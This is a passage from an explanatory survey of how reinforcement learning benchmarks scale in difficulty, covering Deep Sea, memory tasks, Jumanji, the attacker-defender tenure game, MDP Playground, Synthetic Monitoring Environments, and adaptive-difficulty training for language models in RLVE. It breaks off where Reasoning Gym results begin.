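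Random play succeeded more often than the formula predicts. A 2^−N chance of success per episode would give about 95, 52 and 17 successful runs at the three widths. The actual counts are close to the 100, 77 and 31 that a chance of 2^−(N−1) would give. Perhaps a run counted as successful once the diver reached the bottom right square, which takes N − 1 moves to the right, rather than once it collected the treasure, which takes one more.

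If so, some of the A2C runs may have reached the square without collecting anything. But in a separate set of runs, Luo counted only positive returns. Seven of 15 A2C runs at width 14 had found the treasure by that measure, but none had solved the task by the end.

### Larger grids

Osband and colleagues took the steady progression of learning times up to N = 50 as a sign that Bootstrapped DQN would scale further. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) found that Bootstrapped DQN suddenly failed above about N = 50, even with 100,000 episodes. This version had ten networks, so a larger ensemble might have solved larger problems. Even so, steady results up to one size were poor evidence of how the algorithm would perform at larger sizes.

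Later methods have solved larger grids or needed fewer episodes:

| Method | Year of the result | Largest width solved | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic | 2023 | About 14 | 100,000 allowed |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 2023 | About 50 | 100,000 allowed |
| ERSAC | 2023 | 100 | 100,000 allowed |
| ERSAC, longer training | 2023 | 250 | 1,000,000 allowed |
| VAPOR-lite | 2023 | 100 | Within 40,000 |
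| HyperAgent | 2024 | 120 | Roughly proportional to width |
| DP-DQN | 2026 | 50 | About 1,925 on average |

ERSAC, O'Donoghue's own method, adds a bonus for moves whose rewards are uncertain and adjusts the size of the bonus during training. Replaying stored experience reduced the number of episodes it needed to about a quarter. The agent found the treasure sooner and also took less time to start returning to it reliably.

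*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) reports the result for VAPOR-lite, which used almost the same settings as in its Atari experiments. HyperAgent comes from *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024).

DP-DQN, introduced by Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, also helps to identify why ordinary agents fail. It mixes real experience with invented transitions whose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, so unvisited squares look promising. At N = 20 it solved the task in all ten runs, after about 600 episodes on average. Without the invented transitions it failed in all ten, as did ordinary DQN. The network and the 400-number input were the same with and without them, so exploration must have been the obstacle. (The method does need to know roughly how large the rewards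 can be.)

The episode counts in the table aren't strictly comparable. Vashishtha calls a grid solved when the average return over 20 consecutive episodes exceeds 0.9, while the HyperAgent test requires an average of at least 0.99 over 100 evaluations. The networks differ too, and Vashishtha used a larger one for the sweep up to N = 50 than for the comparison at N = 20.

Doubling the grid's width roughly doubles the number of episodes HyperAgent needs, multiplies DP-DQN's by 2.7 and quadruples ERSAC's. With random play, adding just one row and one column doubles the expected number of episodes.

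### Memory length

bsuite's memory length task gets longer without making the reward harder to find. At the first step the agent receives a cue, either −1 or +1. From then on it sees only a 0 in place of the cue, along with the fraction of the episode that has passed. At step N it earns 1 if its action matches the cue and −1 if it doesn't. No earlier action has any effect.

As N grows, the agent has to store one bit of information for longer, but little else about the task changes. The input is always two numbers, and a random agent is right half the time at every N.

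Osband and colleagues used lengths from 1 to 100, with wider gaps between the longer ones, and gave each agent 10,000 episodes. A run passes if its average regret is less than 75% of a random agent's. Random play has a regret of 1 per episode, so a passing agent has to be right in more than 62.5% of the run's episodes.

DQN and Bootstrapped DQN did no better than chance at any length above 1, because their feedforward networks respond only to the current observation. The A2C agent, which had a recurrent network, performed well at lengths up to about 30 steps, beyond which its performance fell abruptly to chance.

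The cut-off matches how A2C was trained. A recurrent network learns what to remember by passing its errors back through the steps that led to them, and bsuite's A2C agent did this over 30 steps at a time. When an episode is longer than that, the cue and the reward fall into different segments, so the network can't use the error at the end to learn to store the cue at the beginning.

In the sweep, the agent failed sharply, whereas a memory that faded a little at each step would have produced a gradual decline. Because little else in the task could go wrong, this suggests that the training window caused the failure. Training with a window of 60 steps would test this directly, since the cut-off should then move to about 60.

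The bsuite task "memory bits" keeps the delay at two steps and raises the number of bits to remember from 1 to 100. In another bsuite task, "umbrella length", only the first decision affects the result, which comes after up to 100 steps of distractions.

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) defined separate lengths for memory and credit assignment. Memory length is how far back the agent has to look to choose well. Credit assignment length is how many steps pass before the best action starts to yield more reward than the alternatives. An N-step Memory Length task has a memory length of N and a credit assignment length of 1. These values are reversed in Deep Sea, because the agent can see its position but moving right yields more reward only after N steps.

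Many existing tests of memory also require long-term credit assignment, and Atari and MuJoCo tasks mostly require little of either. Ni and colleagues therefore built two mazes with corridors of adjustable length. The agent sees the cue at the start of the passive maze, but in the active maze it has to look for the cue, a decision rewarded only at the far end of the corridor. Agents with transformers could remember a cue for 1,500 steps, but transformers did not improve long-term credit assignment.

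Transformers have an advantage here because a late step can refer directly to an early one. *Memo* (2025), which considers corridors of up to 10,000 steps, reports that agents can perform reasonably well by repeatedly compressing the past into a summary, but usually need far more training. The error signal has to pass back through every summary in turn.

Some longer tasks require an agent to replace old information as well as remember it for longer. In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each new corridor begins with a cue that replaces the previous one. The task can be lengthened by extending the corridors, which tests how long an agent can remember a cue, or by adding more corridors, which tests whether it can overwrite a cue it no longer needs.

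### Grid size, items and cubes in Jumanji

Bonnet and colleagues trained a new A2C agent at each of several sizes in three tasks. In Connector, the agent joins pairs of points on a grid with paths that cannot cross, and its score is the share of pairs it connects. The score is the share of the container filled in bin packing, and the share of cubes solved in the Rubik's Cube task.

| Task | Size | Final score |
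|---|---|---|
| Connector | 10×10 grid, 2 pairs | 98.3% |
| Connector | 10×10 grid, 10 pairs | 88.5% |
| Connector | 12×12 grid, 12 pairs | 85.5% |
| Connector | 14×14 grid, 14 pairs | 78.5% |
| Bin packing | 10 items | 99.3% |
| Bin packing | 20 items | 93.4% |
| Bin packing | 30 items | 87.0% |
| Rubik's Cube | 3×3, 3 turns | 98.7% |
| Rubik's Cube | 3×3, 5 turns | 83.8% |
| Rubik's Cube | 3×3, 7 turns | 21.3% |
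| Rubik's Cube | 3×3, 9 turns | 0.0% |
| Rubik's Cube | 4×4, 3 turns | 82.9% |
| Rubik's Cube | 4×4, 5 turns | 0.0% |

A perfect agent would score 100% in every row, so infeasible instances did not cause the losses. However, all sizes of a task used the same training settings, and the agents that scored zero might have learned something with more training.

In the first two rows for Connector, only the number of pairs changes, and adding pairs lowers the score by about 10 points. The agent moves every path at once, with five choices for each, so the number of combined actions rises from 25 to almost 10 million. In the next two rows, the grid and the number of pairs grow together. The score still falls, even though the board becomes less crowded, from one pair per 10 squares to one per 14. Longer paths or the larger number of pairs may be responsible.

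Adding scrambling turns to a 3×3 cube changes the distance to the solution but leaves the input and actions the same. The chance of reversing the scramble with random turns is 1 in 5,832 for three turns and about 1 in 612 million for seven, although other routes improve the odds of solving the cube. The number of scrambling turns is the maximum needed for a solution, though Bonnet and colleagues describe it as the minimum. If the turns are independent, about two-thirds of seven-turn scrambles contain two consecutive turns of the same face, which merge into one turn or cancel out, so the 21.3% score includes many easier cubes.

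Moving from a 3×3 to a 4×4 cube lowers the agent's score by 16 points after three scrambling turns and by 84 after five. The change enlarges the input and doubles the number of available moves, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. Luck alone doesn't explain the results. The odds of reversing five turns by chance on the 4×4 cube are 1 in 60 million, better than for seven turns on the 3×3 cube, yet the agent never solved a 4×4 cube scrambled with five turns. Scrambling and solving the 4×4 cube with only outer-layer turns would keep the number of available moves at 18 and show the effect of the larger input.

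### How small errors add up over many steps

An agent that has learned a task well can still do worse when the task gets longer. Suppose it makes the right move with probability p at each step, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt. It then completes all n steps with probability p^n, which shrinks as n grows if p is less than 1.

If the agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Reducing the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent handle about ten times as many steps at the same success rate.

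Random play in Deep Sea corresponds to p = 0.5 in the formula, which also fits Luo's trained DQN agents. At widths 8 and 10, where all or nearly all of the runs solved the task, their average final returns were 0.83 and 0.79, out of a possible 0.99. Both returns imply a success rate of about 97.8% per step. An agent that knew the best policy but took a random action 4.5% of the time would have the same success rate, since half of its random actions would be right. bsuite's DQN uses a similar rate of random actions, 5%. The drop in return from width 8 to width 10 therefore probably comes from continued exploration rather than worse learning. A2C, which can stop exploring once it is confident, scored 0.99 at both widths.

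The formula underestimates success when an agent can recover from its errors. A wrong step on Frozen Lake's firm ice uses up two moves, but an agent with moves to spare can still reach the goal. The formula also underestimates success when p is an average over agents or instances that differ. If half the agents never err and the other half have p = 0.98, the average is 0.99, and the formula predicts that 37% of attempts at 100 steps will succeed. The actual rate is 57%, because the agents that never err succeed at any task length.

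The choice of score can hide how much harder larger problems are. Connector's score counts each connected pair separately, so it falls only from 98% with two pairs to 79% with 14. If the connections were independent, the share of boards with every pair connected would fall from 97% to 3%. They are not independent, because one path can block another.

The formula overestimates success when errors become more likely as the task goes on, for example because one mistake takes the agent into situations it never met in training. It also can't account for sudden failures. A2C remembered a cue reliably for 30 steps but did no better than chance in slightly longer episodes, and no constant p would produce that drop.

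## Tasks with both kinds of setting and a known best policy

Success on a long task depends on which errors an agent makes and how many. Researchers who know a task's best policy can work out whether an instance is feasible, how much reward an agent lost and which move lost it. Deep Sea has a known best policy, but its only difficulty setting is its width. Raghu and colleagues proposed a board game with a problem size, a nearly continuous setting and a best policy that can be written in one line.

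### The attacker-defender game

The game belongs to a family that grew out of a 1973 paper by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and John Selfridge. Joel Spencer analysed this version in 1994 as the "tenure game", in which the pieces are academics climbing towards tenure and the defender is a dean who can fire them.

The board has levels 0 to K, and pieces can start on any level below K. On each turn, the attacker divides all the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other set moves up a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches level K, and the defender wins by clearing the board first.

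A single number, the potential, determines who should win. If nᵢ is the number of pieces on level i, the potential is

φ = Σ nᵢ × 2^−(K−i).

A piece one step from the top counts 1/2, a piece two steps away counts 1/4, and so on. The defender can always win if φ is below 1, and the attacker can always win otherwise.

In a game with K = 5, two pieces on level 3 and seven on level 1, the potential is 2/4 + 7/16 = 0.9375, so the defender can win. The attacker could put the two level-3 pieces in A and the seven level-1 pieces in B.

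| Defender destroys | Pieces left after they move up | New potential | Who can now force a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the two high pieces | Seven on level 2 | 0.875 | Defender |
| B, the seven low pieces | Two on level 4 | 1 | Attacker |

The defender loses the game by destroying the larger number of pieces. The attacker then puts one of the two remaining pieces in each set, and the piece the defender spares reaches level 5. Raghu and colleagues call such a move a fatal mistake because it turns a winning position into a losing one.

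If the defender destroys A instead, the attacker can do no better than split the seven pieces into four and three. The defender destroys the four, then two of the remaining three, then the last piece, and the potential falls from 0.875 to 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.

### Why the dividing line is exactly 1

Suppose the potential is below 1 and the defender always destroys the set with the higher potential. The surviving set has at most half the total. Each of its pieces then moves up a level, which doubles its potential, so the new total is no higher than the old one. A piece on level K would have a potential of 1, so no piece can get there. Every surviving piece rises on every turn, so the board is empty within K turns.

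If the potential is at least 1, the attacker takes the pieces in order, starting with the highest, and adds them to A until A's potential is exactly 1/2. A's potential cannot skip past 1/2, because both it and 1/2 are whole multiples of the next piece's value. The attacker puts the remaining pieces in B, which also has a potential of at least 1/2. The potential of whichever set survives doubles to at least 1, so the board never empties, and a piece reaches the top within K turns.

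The potential φ is also the expected number of pieces that reach the top if the defender chooses between the two sets by tossing a coin on every turn. Each piece then has an even chance of surviving a turn, whichever set it is in, so a piece on level i reaches the top with probability 2^−(K−i). The chance that at least one piece reaches the top is at most φ, so this defender wins with probability at least 1 − φ.

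### How large a misjudgement the defender can afford

The defender's best policy is to calculate φ(A) − φ(B) and destroy A if the result is positive. This calculation is linear because it multiplies each count of pieces by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a neural network without hidden layers can represent it.

Let d be the difference in potential between the two sets. Destroying the correct set lowers the potential from φ to φ − d, while destroying the wrong one raises it to φ + d. A mistake is therefore fatal only if d is at least 1 − φ, so 1 − φ is the exact margin for error.

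At a potential of 0.5, the defender can misjudge a difference of 0.4 and still be winning, but at 0.95, misjudging a difference of 0.05 puts it in a losing position. Smaller mistakes reduce the margin and correct choices increase it. If the two sets are equal, the choice doesn't affect the potential.

### What the number of levels changes

K is a problem size, and raising it makes the game longer. The defender's only feedback on up to K decisions is a win or loss at the end. In the table, the weight ratio compares a piece one step from the top with a piece on level 0.

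| K | Inputs to the defender's network | Most turns in a game | Weight ratio | Possible potentials on either side of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 16 | 0.9375 and 0.9688 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 512 | 0.9492 and 0.9502 |
| 20 | 42 | 20 | 524,288 | Both 0.9500 to four decimals |

The number of positions grows even faster than the weight ratio. There are 201 starting positions with a potential of exactly 1 when K = 5, and more than two billion when K = 10. Raghu and colleagues prove that the number grows roughly as 2 to the power of a multiple of K².

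At a potential of 0.95, random play wins at least 5% of games for any K, so a longer game does not make the first win exponentially rarer, whereas a wider grid in Deep Sea does. The harder part for the defender is probably working out which of its moves mattered.

Potential moves in steps of 2^−K because every piece counts a multiple of that amount, although Raghu and colleagues describe it as the continuous setting. With K = 5, the nearest values to 0.95 are 30/32, which leaves a margin for error of 2/32, and 31/32, which leaves 1/32. Two experimenters who both aim for 0.95 could therefore run games with margins that differ by a factor of two.

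Rounding can make an instance infeasible. With K = 5, the nearest value to 0.99 is 32/32, where the defender loses against best play. A feasible game with a potential of at least 0.99 needs at least seven levels. The problem size sets the resolution of the continuous setting, so a sweep over potential at small K has only a few distinct points near 1.

### How PPO, A2C and DQN coped

Raghu and colleagues trained new defenders with PPO, A2C and DQN at different values of both settings. The attacker mixed best play with a weaker strategy so that the defender would see varied positions. Starting positions were drawn at random with a fixed potential.

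The first experiments used networks without hidden layers. PPO and A2C struggled at many of the harder settings, while DQN did relatively well. Networks with hidden layers scored higher and varied less between runs, even though the best policy is linear and doesn't need them. The simpler networks could represent that policy, so they must have failed to learn it. With many levels, the enormous range of the weights may be part of the reason.

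With the deeper networks, all three algorithms did noticeably worse at harder settings. DQN was the most stable and A2C generally the weakest. PPO did reasonably well with more levels at the lower of two potentials, but not at the higher one. A difficulty curve that varied only K would therefore have looked different for PPO depending on the potential.

Each setting had only three runs, which is few because chance can decide whether a run succeeds. Irpan (2018), one of the paper's co-authors, reports that three out of ten runs of one algorithm on Pendulum failed, although they differed only in their random seed. The broad decline with difficulty is therefore more dependable than the ranking of the algorithms.

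### Losing to a weaker opponent

A defender that had learned the potential would beat any attacker from a position with potential below 1. To test whether defenders learned it, Raghu and colleagues trained them against an attacker that always played optimally, at a potential of 0.95 and with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 levels. The trained defenders did well against this attacker but significantly worse against the weaker one.

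On each turn, the weaker attacker deliberately splits the total potential unevenly, giving the smaller set 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. From a starting potential of 0.95, a correct reply lowers the potential to between 0.19 and 0.76, and a wrong reply raises it to between 1.14 and 1.71. The correct choice should be obvious, but any mistake on the first turn loses the game.

The best attacker keeps the sets as even as it can, so a defender trained against it gets little practice with lopsided choices. Irpan describes the result as a failure to generalise to non-optimal opponents. The rules, K and the starting potential stayed the same, so the defender performed worse because it had to judge different positions.

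Raghu and colleagues then tested the simplest choice they could find, between an empty set and a set with a single piece. The defenders sometimes destroyed the empty set, and did so more often when K was larger. Most of these mistakes did little harm, because a lone piece on a low level only moves one step closer to the top and the defender can destroy it later. On the level just below the top, the same mistake loses the game at once. The errors show that the networks had not learned the potential, even when their win rate was high.

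### Training the attacker too

One remedy is to train the defender against an attacker that also learns. An attacker that chose how many pieces from each level to put in A would have far too many options, so Raghu and colleagues let it choose a single level instead. Pieces above that level go into one set and pieces below it go into the other, while the software splits the pieces on the level itself to make the two sets as equal as possible. They proved that the attacker can always play optimally this way, and the number of actions grows only linearly with K.

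Potentials just above 1 are hard for the attacker because its margin for error is φ − 1. K also affects the attacker more than the defender, because adding a level lengthens the game and adds an action. The performance of PPO and A2C attackers varied greatly across values of K, and DQN attackers failed almost completely.

At K = 15 and a potential of 1.1, a PPO attacker trained alone learned to beat the best defender. When attacker and defender learned together, the attacker lost from the same potential. It could have forced a win, so it must have lost through its own mistakes. In most two-player games, it would be unclear whether the attacker had played badly or the defender had played very well.

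Defenders trained against a learning attacker generalised noticeably better to the weak attacker, which neither kind of defender had met in training. In another experiment, one DQN played both sides. The defender must judge which of two sets has the higher potential, and the attacker can use the same judgement to search for an even split. This self-play produced significantly stronger defenders than training against a programmed attacker did.

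### Transfer between potentials and between sizes

Raghu and colleagues also trained defenders at different potentials and tested them all at 0.99. Those trained on harder games did better, and the same was true at other test potentials. This may be because easier games leave more room for error. At a potential of 0.7, a defender can start by misjudging a difference of almost 0.3 and still be in a winning position, so the mistake may never affect the final reward. The same misjudgement loses the game when the potential is nearer to 1.

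In another experiment, the defender trained first on games with few levels and then on games with more. Starting with the easier games helped at lower potentials, but at higher potentials the second round of training disrupted what the network had learned in the first.

Transfer between different values of K is harder to test, because the input size depends on K. Raghu and colleagues tested it only from larger to smaller boards. They considered the opposite test unfair, because a network trained on ten levels has no learned weights for the extra low levels of a 20-level board.

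The defenders did worse the further K fell below its training value. But a 15-level game is a 20-level game with the bottom five levels empty, so the relevant weights and the best move in every position are the same. Pieces also leave the bottom levels during a 20-level game, so training had included such positions. A defender that had learned the right weights would have performed just as well at smaller K.

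The choice of starting positions also affects how hard a test is for a trained agent. Defenders trained on a distribution in which most positions looked alike did much worse on other distributions, so K and the potential don't fully determine the difficulty.

### Fewer mistakes but more fatal ones

Because the best move is known for every position, Raghu and colleagues could compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers. They saved the positions a defender met during training, labelled each with the best move, and trained a second network of the same design on them.

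The supervised network chose the correct set more often but won less often. The reinforcement learner earned a higher average reward at every setting tested, and its lead grew with K. The reinforcement learner made more mistakes in total but far fewer fatal ones, especially on larger boards. It also made fewer terminal mistakes, a broader class defined by Raghu and colleagues. These include cases where the attacker should already have been winning but had split the pieces badly, giving the defender a chance to recover.

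An invented example shows how a more accurate defender can end up in a worse position. Two defenders each make ten choices from a potential of 0.95, which leaves a margin of 0.05. The first has 50% accuracy, but the sets differ by only 0.001 in each of its five mistakes, so it loses 0.005 of the margin and is still winning. The second has 90% accuracy, but its one mistake, on the first turn, is between sets that differ by 0.2. That is more than the whole margin, so its position is lost.

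The supervised network's labels marked every wrong choice as equally wrong, whereas the reinforcement learner received only the result of the game, which depends on the mistakes that matter. The supervised network's own mistakes may also have led it into positions that were rare in its training data, which came from another agent's games. Weighting each training example by the difference d would help separate these two explanations, because it would make the choices that matter count more in training without changing the positions.

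### MDP Playground: separate settings for delay, density and noise

Raising K changes the length of the game, the input, the number of positions and the resolution of the potential at once, so a lower score at a larger K has several possible causes. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) instead generates very small tasks in which each source of difficulty has its own setting.

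Their standard discrete task has eight states, two of which end the episode. The agent has eight actions, and the software decides at random which action leads to which state. It then picks certain sequences of states and pays a reward whenever the agent completes one. The main settings are:

- sequence length, the number of states the agent must visit in the right order
- delay, the number of steps between completing a sequence and receiving the reward
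- reward density, the share of possible sequences that earn a reward
- transition noise, the probability that an action leads to a wrong state
- reward noise, the size of the random amounts added to rewards.

Suppose the sequence length is three, the delay is one and the density is 0.25. Six states do not end the episode, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, and 30 of them earn a reward. The agent has to remember its last four observations and actions to play optimally.

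Density, like potential, can take only certain values, even though it looks continuous. With a sequence length of one, only six sequences exist, and a density of 0.25 would require one and a half of them. The nearest possible densities are 1/6 and 1/3. With a sequence length of three, the possible densities are only 1/120 apart.

Rajan and colleagues tested DQN, an improved version called Rainbow, and A3C, a relative of A2C that gathers experience from several copies of a task in parallel. All three did well when rewards were immediate and depended on a single state. Their scores fell as rewards were delayed longer, and fell more sharply as rewards depended on longer sequences of states. Agents need memory to handle either change, and the basic agents had none. Rainbow handled the changes somewhat better than DQN, and both handled delays better than A3C.

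A transition noise of just 0.02 clearly reduced rewards during training. But the agents still made progress when the noise added to the rewards had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward itself.

The team then tested agents trained with transition noise on the same task without noise. This showed that the agents had learned more than their training scores suggested, because the noise itself had partly caused the low scores. A3C sometimes did better after training with noise than after training without it, possibly because the noise made it explore more.

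The small tasks are also quick to run. A complete DQN run took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, compared with four days of processor time for a run on an Atari game. Tests this quick can expose software bugs. When Rainbow performed badly on an image-based version of the task, the team disabled Rainbow's components one at a time and found a bug in the code for one of them.

To test whether results from the eight-state task apply to larger tasks, Rajan and colleagues added delay and transition noise to four Atari games, and changed the time-step length and action range in three simulated robot tasks. For each algorithm, they then ranked the values of a setting by performance and compared the order with that in the eight-state task. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 experiments.

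That is encouraging, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. If more delay lowers the score in both tasks, the correlation is high even when one drop is much larger than the other. A high correlation is also easy to get by chance with few values. With five, a random order gives 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The correlation was zero for DQN in Breakout with added delay. Rajan and colleagues suggest that Breakout's delays are already so long that adding more makes little difference.

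The effects of two settings can depend on each other even when each setting can be changed separately. In the continuous version of the task, the agent moves an object to a target. The distance covered in one step is roughly the action times the step's duration, so doubling one and halving the other largely cancel out. Rajan and colleagues found this inverse relationship when they varied both.

Both the small task and HalfCheetah had a best time-step length. Adjusting the length raised scores by as much as 100% in some cases, so the default had been making the task harder than necessary. The researchers report rewards but do not compare them with the best achievable reward.

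### Synthetic Monitoring Environments: choosing the best policy first

Few games have known exact solutions, and a small rule change can leave a solved game without one. Spencer's original game has an exact solution. *European tenure games* studies a version in which pieces drop to the lowest level instead of leaving the board, and proves only nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the game's value. With 1,024 pieces, the value is between 13 and 15.

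In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) generate a task's best policy first, so they don't have to solve the task to find it. States and actions are both lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The software creates a neural network with fixed random weights and defines the best action in each state as the one the network outputs. The agent has no access to the network, and it earns more reward the closer its action is to the network's.

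An experimenter can therefore calculate the regret at every step, in any state, without finishing the episode. Every action here has an exact error, such as 0.1 when the best value was 0.7 and the agent chose 0.6, whereas in the attacker-defender game the experimenter uses the potential to tell whether a move was fatal.

The hidden network has to use the whole range of actions, or the agent could score well by always choosing the same action. Each layer subtracts 0.5 from its inputs, multiplies them by a matrix with orthogonal rows, and maps the results back to numbers between 0 and 1. If the states are spread evenly over their range, the best actions are spread almost evenly too.

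The table lists the main settings in Pleiss's software package *SME-RL* (2026), with the values that the team used as its starting point.

| Setting | Kind | Starting value | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a state | Problem size | 8 | The agent has more to take in |
| Numbers in an action | Problem size | 4 | The agent has more to get right at each step |
| Depth of the hidden network | Problem size | 1 | The best action depends on the state in a more complicated way |
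| Steps between rewards | Problem size | 1 | Feedback comes less often |
| Minimum reward | Continuous | 0 | An action must be closer to the best one to earn anything |
| Survival threshold | Continuous | 0 | A poor action is more likely to end the episode |

Both continuous settings control the margin for error. Unlike potential, they have the same resolution at every problem size, so an experimenter can change the margin and the input length independently.

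Pleiss and colleagues varied the settings one at a time and trained PPO, SAC and TD3, another method for continuous actions, ten times at each value. The algorithms had different weaknesses:

- PPO coped best with long gaps between rewards, which the team attributes to the way it spreads credit over many steps. It suffered most from a higher minimum reward.
- SAC was the most robust to larger states and actions.
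- TD3 did exceptionally well on the simpler tasks, but its performance deteriorated fastest as the states and actions grew.

A comparison at only one task size could thus have favoured either TD3 or SAC, depending on the size. All three algorithms used the standard training settings of a public software library, and tuning those settings for each task might change their ranking. The team presents the experiments mainly as a check that established algorithms behave as expected.

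### Testing outside the range and training on imperfect data

Every number in the state stays between 0 and 1 during an episode. The hidden network also produces outputs for numbers outside that range, so the team could test trained agents on states they would never encounter in an episode. Accuracy (1 minus the average error) fell by 1.4% just outside the range and by 5.1% in the region farthest from it.

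These small drops may overstate how well the agents had generalised. Far from the normal range, the hidden network's outputs tend towards 0 or 1. An agent that also limits its actions to between 0 and 1 may end up at the same extreme, and so match the best action without having learned the rule. Pleiss and colleagues advise caution with such agents.

An agent can also get a high accuracy score while ignoring the state. If the best actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that always answers 0.5 has an average error of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.75. The whole range from ignoring the state to perfect play therefore lies between 0.75 and 1.

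A known best policy can also supply training data of known quality. The team recorded 50,000 steps from a policy that blended the best action with a varying amount of noise. They then trained two methods on the recordings: behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and implicit Q-learning, which also uses the rewards to favour the better ones. The table shows their accuracy.

| Noise in the data | Depth of the hidden network | Recorded policy | Behaviour cloning | Implicit Q-learning |
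|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| None | 10 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| None | 50 | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| Highest level | 1 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.912 |
| Highest level | 10 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Highest level | 50 | 0.840 | 0.770 | 0.780 |

In the first three rows, the data contain no mistakes, so only the complexity of the best policy can explain the decline. At a depth of 50, both methods do little better than an agent that always answers 0.5. With the noisiest data, implicit Q-learning clearly improves on the policy it learned from when the depth is 1 or 10, but not when it is 50. In an ordinary benchmark, it would be hard to tell whether the data or the complexity of the task had limited the method's performance.

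This precision makes the tasks less realistic. The numbers in a state do not describe a robot or a maze, and the tasks have no sudden collisions or narrow passages. After each action, the software shifts the state and folds any number that leaves the range back into it. This keeps the states evenly spread, so no part of the task is especially hard to reach.

The reward also depends only on how close the agent's action is to the hidden action, so the agent never has to accept a loss now to gain more later. Longer gaps between rewards make good actions harder to identify, but they don't require the agent to plan ahead. An algorithm could solve these tasks and still never find the treasure in Deep Sea.

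## Length and size settings for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model is the policy, each word or part of a word it writes is an action, and an episode is usually one complete answer. In mathematics, programming and puzzles, a program can check the answer and set the reward. Many of these tasks have a problem size, such as the number of items in a list to sort. Developers use this size to choose training problems, and researchers use it to find where a model starts to fail.

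### RLVE: raising the difficulty as the model improves

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 environments for training language models with reinforcement learning. Each combines a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. A whole number d, from 0 upwards, sets the difficulty, but its meaning differs between environments.

| Task | What d sets | d = 0 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
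|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | Length of the list, about 3 × 1.1^d | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Find a route that visits every point of a network once | Number of points, d + 3 | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| Find the lowest point of a polynomial | Degree, 2(d + 1) | 2 | 22 | 42 |
| Find an integral | Parts in the expression, d + 2 | 2 | 12 | 22 |

A model that can solve the harder problems in an environment can also solve the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort 11 numbers can sort ten by adding an eleventh that is smaller than the rest, then deleting it from the answer.

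Many of the generators start with a solution and build the problem around it. For the route problem, the software first draws a path through all the points and then adds other connections at random, so every problem has a solution. RoboTwin-Phys, by contrast, had to run a planner on each robot task to remove the impossible ones.

For each environment, the software keeps a range of levels and draws each problem's d evenly from it. The range changes as follows:

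1. Training starts with level 0 alone.
2. The software counts how many of the model's answers at the highest level are correct.
3. Once it has counted answers to at least eight problems, it checks the success rate. If the rate is 90% or more, the highest level rises by one.
4. The count then starts again, whether or not the level rose.
5. The range never covers more than four levels, so a model that has reached level 6 practises on levels 3 to 6.

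Gym's copying and adding tasks lengthened their inputs in much the same way. With language models, the learning algorithm gives an extra reason to do it. Zeng and colleagues used DAPO, which has the model answer each problem several times and discards the problem if every answer earns the same reward. Suppose the model writes eight answers, each simply right or wrong, and gets each one right with probability p. The answers will differ with probability

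1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

This is 99% at p = 0.5, but only 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so the model learns almost nothing from the computing time spent on problems that are far too easy or far too hard.

### Adaptive and fixed difficulty compared

Zeng and colleagues compared the rule with fixed ranges of d on two tasks, sorting and multiplication. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on levels 0–1, 0–20 or 0–100, or with the adaptive range. With levels 0–1, the model soon mastered every problem and stopped learning. With the wider ranges, it kept learning, but many problems were unsuitable. If the formula holds up to level 100, about half of the levels from 0 to 100 in the sorting task would need lists of more than 350 numbers.

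The adaptive range matched or beat the fixed range of 0–20 on test problems from levels 0 to 19, even though the fixed range covered almost exactly those levels.

The team then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps with the adaptive rule, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave consistently worse results than the adaptive rule on 50 environments the models had never seen. The fixed range was bound to be wasteful, since no environment's adaptive range had gone above level 12. A separate fixed range for each environment would have been a stronger baseline, but an experimenter would have to know in advance how far the model would get in each one.

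In the paper's best-known result, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments after it had stopped improving on a dataset of about 136,000 problems. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the old dataset raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing. But the 400 environments also introduced new kinds of problem, so the 3.37-point gain does not measure the effect of adaptive difficulty alone. Variety clearly mattered, since models trained on 256 environments did better on unseen ones than models trained on 16, four or one, even though a single environment can generate endless problems.

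A longer problem can also carry a smaller penalty for each mistake, though it gives the model more chances to make one. In the sorting environment, an answer with x of N numbers in the right place earns (x/N)^10. An otherwise correct answer with two numbers swapped earns 0.006 on a list of five and 0.35 on a list of 20.

### Reasoning Gym: easy and hard settings

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 problem generators with adjustable difficulty. Some settings change the size of a problem, such as the number of points in a network or the length of a word. Others change only its style, such as the names of variables.

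Existing models were tested at an easy and a hard setting of each task. The table shows how far accuracy fell for two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

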